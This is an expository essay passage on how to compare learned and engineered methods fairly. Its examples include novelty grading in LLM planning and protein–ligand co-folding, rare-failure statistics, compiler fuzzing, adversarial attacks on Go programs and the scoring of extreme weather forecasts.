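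GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, so newer models would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with them. In a June 2026 talk listed in ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Seipp said that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice", and recommended having it write parts of a planner instead. A *leaderboard* on Corrêa's website gives results for this approach on 720 tasks from the same eight domains. GPT-5 wrote heuristics, which are rules for estimating how far a state is from the goal. A simple planner using those heuristics solved 450 tasks, and a leading conventional planner solved 448. Results again varied widely by domain, with GPT-5's heuristics solving more tasks in four domains, the same number in one and fewer in three.

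### Testing on new families

None of those results come from a family that was new to the models. Researchers who control a model's training can test its performance on new families directly by leaving whole families out of the training data.

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports such a test on a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. After training, the model did well on new problems from the domains it was trained on, but it produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two other domains. It wrote actions in the correct form and rarely broke the rules, but it looped without getting closer to the goal. The paper warns against generalising from one small model and two domains. Still, the result shows that testing only on new problems from the training domains can miss this kind of failure.

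A model can also fail on a new family merely because the test problems are larger than those it was trained on. *GADAR* (2026) trains a planning model on seven domains and tests it on an eighth, leaving out each of the eight domains in turn. To separate the effect of size from that of new rules, it tests the model on small problems like those in training and on problems up to ten times larger. A model that solves only the small ones can handle the new rules but not the larger size. *GADAR* also uses results from other domains to choose which stage of training to test, so the model isn't tuned to the test domain.

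### Grading by similarity in drug research

Planning domains have clear boundaries, but most real problems differ only in degree. Researchers who predict how drugs bind to proteins have therefore started to measure how similar each test problem is to the training data.

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. The drug molecule is called a *ligand*, and its position in the pocket is called a *pose*. Physics-based docking programs start with the protein's structure, try many poses, and score each with equations that approximate the forces between atoms. Learned *co-folding* models, such as AlphaFold3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together, using only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. These models learn from experimentally determined structures. Laboratories have studied few drug-like molecules in more than one or two pockets, so the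 most important data are scarce.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues built a test called Runs N' Poses for *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026). It contains 2,600 protein–ligand pairs released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four co-folding models they tested. For each pair, they found the most similar pair in the training data and scored the similarity from 0 to 100 by multiplying how much of the pocket matched by how closely the two ligands' poses overlapped. All four models were less accurate on pairs with lower similarity scores.

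Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain why the learned methods did worse on unfamiliar pairs. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the exact shape of each protein with its ligand bound, its success rate stayed roughly level across the grades. This doesn't show that docking would outperform the learned methods in practice, because nobody knows a protein's exact bound shape in advance. When the program had to use protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold3, it too did worse on unfamiliar pairs.

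Another baseline just copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training example and adjusted it slightly. On familiar pairs, it placed the ligand almost as accurately as AlphaFold3. A newer model, Boltz-2, was trained on more than 25,000 additional structures. The added structures made more of the test pairs familiar but did not noticeably improve the model's results on unfamiliar ones.

The study also shows that choosing test structures by date does not guarantee they are novel. Every test structure was newer than the training data, yet 75% of the ligands scored above 50 for similarity. Another common rule treats proteins as different when less than 40% of their sequence matches, but many pairs that pass it have nearly the same pocket.

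Novel cases are therefore rare. In a version of the test on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, only 76 of 2,073 pairs fall in the most novel group, with similarity below 20. If a method succeeds on half of those 76, its success rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so moderate differences between methods would be hard to detect.

### When familiar cases decide the winner

In *PoseX*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 23 methods on newly released structures and concluded that AI outperforms physics-based docking. Their more realistic test was cross-docking, in which a program must fit a ligand into a protein structure determined with a different ligand. The learned method SurfDock succeeded in 77% of cases and AlphaFold3 in about 69%. Two well-known physics-based programs, Discovery Studio and Glide, reached 44% and 38%. GNINA, the best program in the physics-based group,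 reached 54%, but it scores poses with a neural network.

However, 96 of the 109 proteins in the cross-docking test had pockets similar to those in older public structures. On the other 13, the physics-based programs did about as well as before and placed ligands more accurately than most of the learned methods. The average error of the co-folding model Chai-1 rose from 2.4 to 5.7 ångströms, where an error of up to 2 usually counts as success. SurfDock's rose only from 1.6 to 2.4. Some learned methods therefore depend less on familiar pockets than others, but 13 proteins are too few for a firm ranking.

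An overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learned method succeeds on 80% of familiar cases and 30% of novel ones, while an engineered method succeeds on 50% of both. If *f* is the share of familiar cases, the learned method's overall rate is

0.8*f* + 0.3(1 − *f*).

With 88% familiar cases, as in the cross-docking test, the learned method beats the engineered one 74% to 50%. With 10% familiar cases, it loses 35% to 50%. The two are level when 40% of cases are familiar. A company that works on well-studied proteins and one that looks for entirely new targets could correctly choose different methods from the same data.

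In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) instead graded novelty by counting the public structures available for each protein's family. In a small test of poses, they compared 50 proteins that were each the only known member of their family with 50 from well-studied families.

| Method | Success, well-studied families | Success, novel families |
|---|---|---|
| smina (conventional docking) | 86% | 62% |
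| SigmaDock (learned docking) | 80% | 52% |
| DiffDock-L (learned docking) | 54% | 18% |
| Boltz-2 (co-folding), protein sequence only | 66% | 2% |
| Boltz-2, with sequences of related proteins | 66% | 46% |

The docking program smina did not learn from these families during the test, but its success rate still fell by 24 points on the novel proteins. These proteins therefore seem to have been harder, and memorisation probably accounts for only part of the learned methods' losses. Škrinjar and colleagues found no difference in difficulty, perhaps because they measured novelty differently. The 24-point drop also has a margin of error of about 17 points, since each group had 50 proteins.

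The docking programs received each protein's exact bound shape and Boltz-2 did not, so the two rows for Boltz-2 are comparable only with each other. When Boltz-2 received only the protein's own sequence, its success rate was 2%. Adding the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, which contain clues to the protein's structure, raised it to 46%. An experimenter who ran only the first test would have concluded that Boltz-2 fails almost completely on novel families, when much of that apparent failure came from a missing input.

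Most of *MIRAGE* is about a different task, predicting how tightly a ligand binds. On protein families with five or fewer known structures, a simple learned model that had never trained on the family it was predicting beat the co-folding model Nesso-1. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the measured values, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1. The conventional scoring program smina did no better on familiar families than on unfamiliar ones, but its correlation over all families was only about 0.1, so a method's consistency can reflect equally poor performance on familiar and new problems.

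Researchers disagree about what kind of novelty makes predictions worse. Škrinjar and colleagues blame unfamiliar poses in otherwise familiar pockets. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, who studied binding strength rather than poses, found that the protein's family mattered but the ligand's similarity did not. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* fits the second view better. It compares predictions with new structures of hundreds of ligands bound to one already-studied protein. Three co-folding models put 90% to 92% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program, and they also worked on ligands unlike those in their training data. However, putting a ligand in the right area is an easier standard than getting its pose right.

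A model can both memorise and learn physics. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, found evidence of both in Boltz-2.

### Building and auditing a test set

Experimenters should first write down which problems their claim covers and list the families those problems fall into. They should then draw families at random, before running either method, because choosing the families themselves may favour one method unintentionally. Results vary so much between families that it is usually better to test more families than to test more problems from each.

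The developers of both methods should finish their work before anyone generates the test problems. Contests with hidden targets enforce this. Without such a contest, experimenters can publish the problem generator but choose its random seed only after both methods are final. They should also ask someone outside both teams to invent problem families with new rules. Including easy problems from each family would help show whether a method fails because it can't handle the rules or because it can't handle large problems.

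Experimenters can pair each problem with a copy that has different names but the same solution. An engineered method that ignores names can check these pairs, because it should solve both versions or neither. If its results differ, the renaming has also changed the problem itself.

The next step is to grade every problem by its similarity to the training data. It helps to grade features such as the protein and the ligand separately, because a single score can't show which of them causes failures. Where developers keep their training data secret, experimenters have to substitute public data, as *MIRAGE* does. A measure is also more useful if users can apply it to their own problems. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, point out that the Runs N' Poses score requires the experimental pose, which is what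 a user wants to predict. They found that agreement among 25 repeated predictions, which requires no experiment, was a better sign of a correct answer.

An audit can then check for leakage by running methods that should fail, such as one that copies the answer to the most similar training problem or one that lacks information the task requires. If such a method scores well, a high score on the test is not good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues trained a model to predict how strongly a ligand binds to a protein from a description of the protein alone. When they split the data at random, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.64 with the measured values. When they kept whole protein families out of training, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33.

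Auditors should also read a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises disguised problems, and check that every method had the inputs its users would normally provide. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form in which researchers must argue, for each type of leakage, that their study is free of it. The engineered method's developers should answer similar questions about which problems they used while writing and tuning their rules.

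Experimenters should report results separately for each grade of novelty, with the number of families and a confidence interval, so that readers can weight them by the cases they expect to face. Once the problems are public, later models may be trained on them, so anyone who repeats the comparison will need new problems.

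## Measuring rare and worst-case failures

Even on well-chosen new problems, the method with the better average can be more dangerous. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two controllers for its drug pumps (the numbers here are invented). The engineered controller's doses are off by 3% on average and never by more than 10%. The learned controller's doses are usually off by 1%, but once in 100,000 doses it delivers ten times the right amount. That 900% error is so rare that it adds only 0.009 percentage points to the average. The learned controller's average error is still about a third of the engineered controller's, but in a hospital that gives a million doses a year, it would deliver about ten of these overdoses a year.

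Experimenters therefore have to measure *tail error*, the error on the rarest or most extreme cases, separately from the average, as forecasters score record heat separately from ordinary days. But an ordinary test may contain no such cases. If one dose in 100,000 is an overdose, a trial of 1,000 doses has a 99% chance of including none.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a method fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

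(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so taking logarithms gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the self-driving car discussed earlier, a million miles without a failure therefore ruled out only failure rates above three per million miles. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

Some requirements are far too strict to test this way. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They point out that even at this rate, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft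 or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000.

The count also restarts whenever anyone changes the system, because a repair can introduce a new fault. This is a particular problem for learned methods, since retraining a network to fix one error may change its behaviour elsewhere.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, it would take 1.14 million years of testing one copy to see a failure, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once.

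Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which developers fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bug fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

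The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Voting still helps, but less than it would if failures were independent. An engineer who runs a learned method alongside an engineered one therefore can't multiply their failure rates to find how often both will fail together.

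These limits apply to comparisons too, because experimenters can't tell which of two methods fails more often until they have seen failures. Suppose one method fails once per million trials and the other twice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, experimenters need to see about 70 failures, which takes about 23 million trials of each method. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show which of two design approaches is more reliable only where failures occur more often than roughly once in 10 million hours. For rarer failures, people have to extrapolate or rely on other kinds of argument.

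### Prior evidence, weighted simulation and proof

One reply is that engineers know more about a system than its test results. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what happens if they don't. For someone with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system with *t*₀ failure-free hours will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If the only evidence is that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of completing another 1,000. Prior evidence can improve these odds, but it has to be very strong. If a development process has produced an acceptable system *n* times out of *n*, one estimate of the chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system falls short.

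Expert judgment has a similar weakness. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating an expert's doubts mathematically. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the system always fails, so the expert can safely claim only that the next use has at most about a 1% chance of failure.

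Experimenters can also skip the uneventful driving and simulate only the dangerous situations. Suppose that a child runs in front of a given car once in 100,000 hours of driving, and that the braking system can kill someone only by failing at that moment. If experimenters simulate 3,000 such incidents and the system brakes correctly in all of them, its failure rate is below about one per 1,000 incidents, or one per 100 million hours of driving. Establishing the same bound on the road would take 300 million hours of driving.

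The general technique is *importance sampling*. Experimenters simulate hard cases more often than they occur, then correct for having done so:

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *w*.

Here *n* is the number of simulated cases, and the sum runs over the failures. Each failure's weight *w* is the probability of that case in real use divided by its probability in the simulation.

The result depends on those real-world probabilities, so if children run into the road three times as often as the experimenters assumed, the bound triples. A test made up only of children running into the road will also miss crashes caused by the system braking for no reason on an empty motorway. A learned method may fail in situations that no engineer would consider hard, so a simulation weighted towards an engineered method's known weaknesses could make the learned one look safer than it is.

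In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that such tests raise other concerns, such as whether the software that runs them and judges the outputs is correct. They also deny having set any fixed limit on what testing can establish, since that depends on the system and the evidence available.

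A proof avoids the need to count failures. But Littlewood and Strigini cautioned in 1993 that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They considered the risk of a mistake much easier to reduce than the risk of a mismatch.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that such evidence bears on the probability that a system is perfect, rather than on how often it fails. This is especially useful for systems with long working lives. If engineers are 99.9% sure that a proof and all its assumptions hold, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the proved property will never fail, however long the system runs. With no prior knowledge, the formula above gives the same assurance only after a failure-free test 999 times as long as the system's working life. But the engineers still have to justify the 99.9%,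 and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often supposedly proved properties turn out to be false.

### Random tests of compilers

Compilers are good subjects for comparing testing with proof because computers can generate as many test programs as needed. The most serious kind of compiler bug is a *miscompilation*, in which the compiler produces, without warning, a program that does the wrong thing.

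John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah built two tools, YARPGen and Csmith, that look for miscompilations by generating random C programs. YARPGen predicts what each of its programs should print. Csmith can't, so testers compile each program with several compilers and compare the results. If one compiler's result differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. The test programs must have only one correct meaning, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, and a program that relied on any of them could give different results even if every compiler were correct.

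In March 2026, Regehr (2026) tested the C compiler written by Claude agents. In earlier tests, it had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly, used another tool to shrink each failing program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, Regehr found no more miscompilations in about 200,000 YARPGen programs, and then none in about 200,000 Csmith programs.

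By the rule of three, the repaired compiler miscompiles fewer than about 1.5 in 100,000 programs of each kind. The Csmith result is more convincing than the YARPGen one because Regehr used only YARPGen's programs to guide the repairs. The fixes therefore also worked on programs from a generator he hadn't used to choose them.

Neither bound covers programs unlike those the tools generate. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which introduced Csmith, lists strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory allocation among the features Csmith did not yet generate. Regehr has no doubt that Claude's compiler contains more bugs outside the two tools' range. Most of the 11 bugs were mistakes a programmer might make without reading the C standard carefully, such as treating an unsigned number as signed. Regehr doesn't recall ever finding a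 bug like that in GCC.

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing 11 compilers, including some that companies routinely use for safety-critical devices. Each crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. They also compiled a million random programs with many versions of two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM.

| Compiler | Generator | Programs | Share miscompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
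| Claude's compiler, original | Csmith | 101 | 14% |
| Claude's compiler, original | YARPGen | 101 | 5% |
| Claude's compiler, after 11 fixes | YARPGen | about 200,000 | none found (below 0.0015%) |
| Claude's compiler, after 11 fixes | Csmith | about 200,000 | none found (below 0.0015%) |
| LLVM 2.4 | Csmith | 1,000,000 | 7.5% |
| LLVM 2.8 | Csmith | 1,000,000 | 0.0002% |
| GCC 4.5.0 | Csmith | 1,000,000 | 0.0054% |

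The table's comparison is unfair to GCC 4.5.0, which ranks below the repaired compiler. Yang and colleagues ran GCC at five optimization levels, and most bugs that random testing finds in mature compilers are in their optimizers, which rewrite a program to make it faster. Regehr says Claude's compiler doesn't optimize, so it avoids the hardest part of the job. With optimization turned off, Csmith had found only two miscompilation bugs in GCC. A fair comparison would either require both compilers to produce equally fast code or turn off GCC's optimizer.

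The rates also depend on who has already used the generator. Before releasing version 2.8, LLVM's developers had fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith found. The fixes improved LLVM but also made Csmith a less independent test of it. Experimenters comparing a learned compiler with an engineered one should therefore use a generator that neither team has seen.

CompCert, the verified compiler, did better than all the others. The miscompilations that Yang and colleagues found in it were in its *trusted base*, the parts of a verified system that its proof takes for granted. Six bugs were in the unverified code that first processes the source program. Two came from an incomplete description of the target processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues then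 tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no miscompilations.

This is some of the best evidence that proof prevents real failures, because the same tool found bugs in the optimizing stages of every other compiler it tested. It also shows that a proved system still needs testing, since only tests revealed that the proof's assumptions were incomplete.

### Searching for the worst case

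Random tests find failures in proportion to how often they occur. An *adversarial search* instead uses each result to look for inputs that make a method fail. The best-known example comes from the board game Go.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program by playing it against frozen copies of KataGo for thousands of games, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

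An attacker trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it at a superhuman setting. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Amateurs could beat the attacker at ordinary Go, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Sampling games against normal opponents would probably never have revealed the weakness.

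Their first attacker had used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a hand-written rule that forbids passing while it could still change the result, and the rule had little effect on KataGo's strength. But it covered only the failure they already knew about, and they found the ring attack by repeating the search against the version with the rule.

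Others tried to train the weakness away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

For the first defence, KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training games, and KataGo then never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker against the new version, using 8% of the computing power the defence had taken, and the retrained attacker won 92% of games. For the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker but lost 42% of its games to the last one, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, and that program was also vulnerable to the ring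 attack.

The defences did help. A separate attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move but, according to the project's web page, *Iterated adversarial training*, in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, most of the successful attacks were variations on a trick that an amateur can easily learn to counter. Training on many examples of the trick did not enable the networks to handle new variations reliably.

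Attackers also need the chance to adapt to the final version of each method being compared. If Tseng and colleagues had tested the first defence only against the old attacker, they would have reported a complete success. Attackers should have the same computing budget and equivalent access for each method. Equivalent access is hard to define, because reading an engineered program's source code may help an attacker more than reading a network's parameters.

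A search can prove that a failure exists, but when it finds none, a different attacker or a larger search might still find one. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their result as a lower bound on how badly KataGo can be exploited. Finding a failure also doesn't show how often it would occur in ordinary use. That frequency may not matter in computer security, where an attacker can repeat a successful trick indefinitely. It matters more for a bridge, because wind isn't chosen to exploit weaknesses in the design.

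### Consistency on easy questions

Rare failures are also easy to miss when a model answers each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

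The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. People who automate a task need it to work every time, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with these than with text questions.

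Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. Because the exam was built partly by searching for failures, its error rates will be higher than those for everyday questions chosen at random. The newest models are also getting better at it. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months.

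Researchers have found similar inconsistency on older tests. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for 21 models on reworded versions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The median model's accuracy was 93.8%, but the median share of problems that a model solved reliably across different wordings was 77.8%. The median model also solved at least one reworded version of 64% of the problems it had failed in their original wording.

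Neither study included an engineered method. Repeating questions would be an unfair way to compare one with a learned model, because most engineered programs always give the same answer to the same input and would look perfectly consistent even when they were wrong. Changing the input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer would test both kinds of method more fairly, but the exam would still be too small to establish high reliability. By the rule of three, a model that passed all 136 groups of questions could still fail on about 2% of similar groups.

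### Choosing a sampled, searched or proved bound

A sampled bound is appropriate when experimenters can draw realistic cases and the tolerable failure rate is high enough to test. To check the rate before they start, they can divide three by it, which gives the number of cases the system must complete without a failure. A limit of one failure in 10,000 requires 30,000 such cases. That is practical for a program that sorts medical images, but not for a new surgical robot unless a trustworthy simulator exists. Experimenters need more cases if they expect a few failures.

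Adversarial search is the better choice when someone may attack the system, or when a single failure would be enough to reject it. It is also useful before a sampled test, because it can reveal which situations a weighted simulation should include. Experimenters should then estimate separately how often those situations arise, so that they don't rank one method below the other merely because it fails on an input that will never occur.

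When the tolerable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, the remaining option is proof, which requires an adequate specification. Learned methods can still be used, since engineers can prove some properties of small neural networks and put a verified checker around larger ones. The components that the proof assumes are correct must still be sampled and searched for failures, as experience with CompCert showed.

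Safety standards have not resolved the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but states that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the standard's users could not agree on what reliability to infer when developers followed the recommended practices.

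The two methods may come with different evidence, typically a proof for the engineered method and a long record of successful tests for the learned one. Experimenters should run both on the same samples, search both for failures in the same way, and credit the proof only with ruling out the failures its specification covers. If the requirement is at most one failure per billion hours, a few million hours without a failure are not enough to accept either a learned method or an engineered method that lacks a proof. Much of the engineered software in use today has no such proof.

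## Scoring extreme events: learned and physics-based weather forecasts

Extreme weather is rare in any one place but common across the planet, so researchers comparing weather forecasts can count failures directly instead of inferring an upper bound on the failure rate from a test with no failures. But studies since 2024 disagree about whether learned or physics-based methods forecast extremes better, largely because they score the forecasts differently.

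### How the two kinds of forecast work

An engineered forecast starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines recent measurements with an earlier forecast. A program then solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a grid, in short time steps. The usual benchmark is HRES, a model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs with grid points about 9 km apart. Such models take hours to run on a supercomputer.

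A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, as described in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024), takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Its developers trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines old measurements with a physics-based model. Learned models produce forecasts in minutes, but they still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting point.

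Record-breaking events are a hard test for learned models because the values fall outside the range of the training data for that place and month. The equations of physics still hold at temperatures never measured there, but a network has to extrapolate. Training data from other places may help, since a record temperature for London would be ordinary on a summer day in Madrid.

### Conflicting results

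Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

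The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every *lead time*, the time between a forecast's issue and the moment it describes. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in their training data.

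Olivetti and Messori had judged learned models more favourably. On the most extreme 5% of temperatures and wind speeds worldwide, GraphCast beat HRES at most lead times. But they had pooled all locations before picking that 5%, so their hot extremes came mainly from places that are always hot. When they set a separate threshold for each location, the methods performed more similarly and few differences were statistically significant. HRES also did better on hot extremes in several regions, including North America and East Asia.

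In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues used a third scoring method in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* and found that GraphCast scored better than HRES on records for temperature, wind, air pressure and rain at every lead time. They suspected that Zhang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion because that study measured errors only where a record had occurred.

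### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a town's record high is 40°C, and a weather pattern brings 42°C on 10 days out of 100 and 36°C on the other 90. Nobody can tell in advance which days will reach 42°C. A cautious forecaster always predicts the average, 36.6°C, and an alarmist always predicts 42°C.

| Score (lower is better) | Cautious forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, record days only | 29.2 | 0 |
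| Average squared error, all days | 3.24 | 32.4 |
| Threshold-weighted squared error, all days | 0.4 | 18 |

If people judge forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately 2.5 units too high. The inflated forecast had about ten times the squared error overall (6.96 against 0.67), but it scored better on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

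The score in the table's first row is

(1/*R*) Σ (forecast − outcome)²,

where *R* is the number of records that occurred and the sum runs over those records only. The score in the last row uses every case. If *f* and *y* are the distances of the forecast and the outcome above the old record, negative when they fall below it, each case adds the following amount before averaging:

| Case | What happened | Amount added |
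|---|---|---|
| Hit | The model forecast a record and one occurred | (*f* − *y*)² |
| Miss | A record occurred without a forecast of one | *y*² |
| False alarm | The model forecast a record and none occurred | *f*² − 2*fy* |
| Neither | No record, forecast or observed | 0 |

On each of the 90 cooler days, the alarmist's forecast is 2 degrees above the record and the outcome is 4 below it. That adds 4 + 16 = 20, which averages to 18 over all 100 days. The cautious forecaster misses ten records by 2 degrees each, which adds 4 each time and averages to 0.4.

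This score is also biased, because it penalises false alarms three times as heavily as equally large misses. A forecast 2 degrees above the record with an outcome 2 degrees below it adds 12, while a forecast 2 degrees below the record with an outcome 2 degrees above it adds only 4. A cautious forecaster that never issues a warning therefore wins easily.

### One set of forecasts, three scores

In October 2026, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of score mattered in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhang had led the study that favoured physics. The team compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, using forecasts from 708 start times in 2022 with lead times of 1 to 10 days. All four models started from the same analyses, and the team checked them against the same observations and the same list of records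 over land.

HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind when scored only on the records that occurred, as Zhang and colleagues had also found. When the same forecasts were evaluated with the threshold-weighted score, HRES was the worst of the four at longer lead times and Aurora was generally the best.

Counts of hits, misses and false alarms explain the reversal. In this table, "missed" is the share of actual records that the model did not forecast, and "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not occur.

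| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

HRES predicted record-breaking events much more often than the learned models, so it correctly predicted more of them but also raised more false alarms. For heat, false alarms made up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted score, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's.

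The learned models make less extreme forecasts because their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead produces one physically possible course of the weather, which can include a record even when a record is unlikely.

A forecast can therefore be badly adjusted and still useful. If a model is always 3 degrees too low on the hottest days, a user who knows this can add 3 degrees. This kind of correctable error is *miscalibration*. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones, which no such adjustment can supply. Biegert and colleagues separated the two with the formula

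score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score for always predicting the average outcome. To find the other terms, they replaced each forecast with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts. The replacements' improvement in score over the original forecasts measures miscalibration, and their improvement over always predicting the average measures discrimination.

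All four models had similar discrimination, though Pangu-Weather's was the weakest, so most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. HRES's miscalibration grew sharply with lead time. But a forecast scores best on this measure by predicting the average, which HRES was not designed to do.

The third score, from the June study, removes miscalibration first. It uses the outcomes in the test data to turn each forecast into a range of probabilities, then scores the part of that range beyond the record. With this score, HRES was best at short lead times in October but no longer consistently ahead, and Aurora and GraphCast beat it on cold records at longer lead times.

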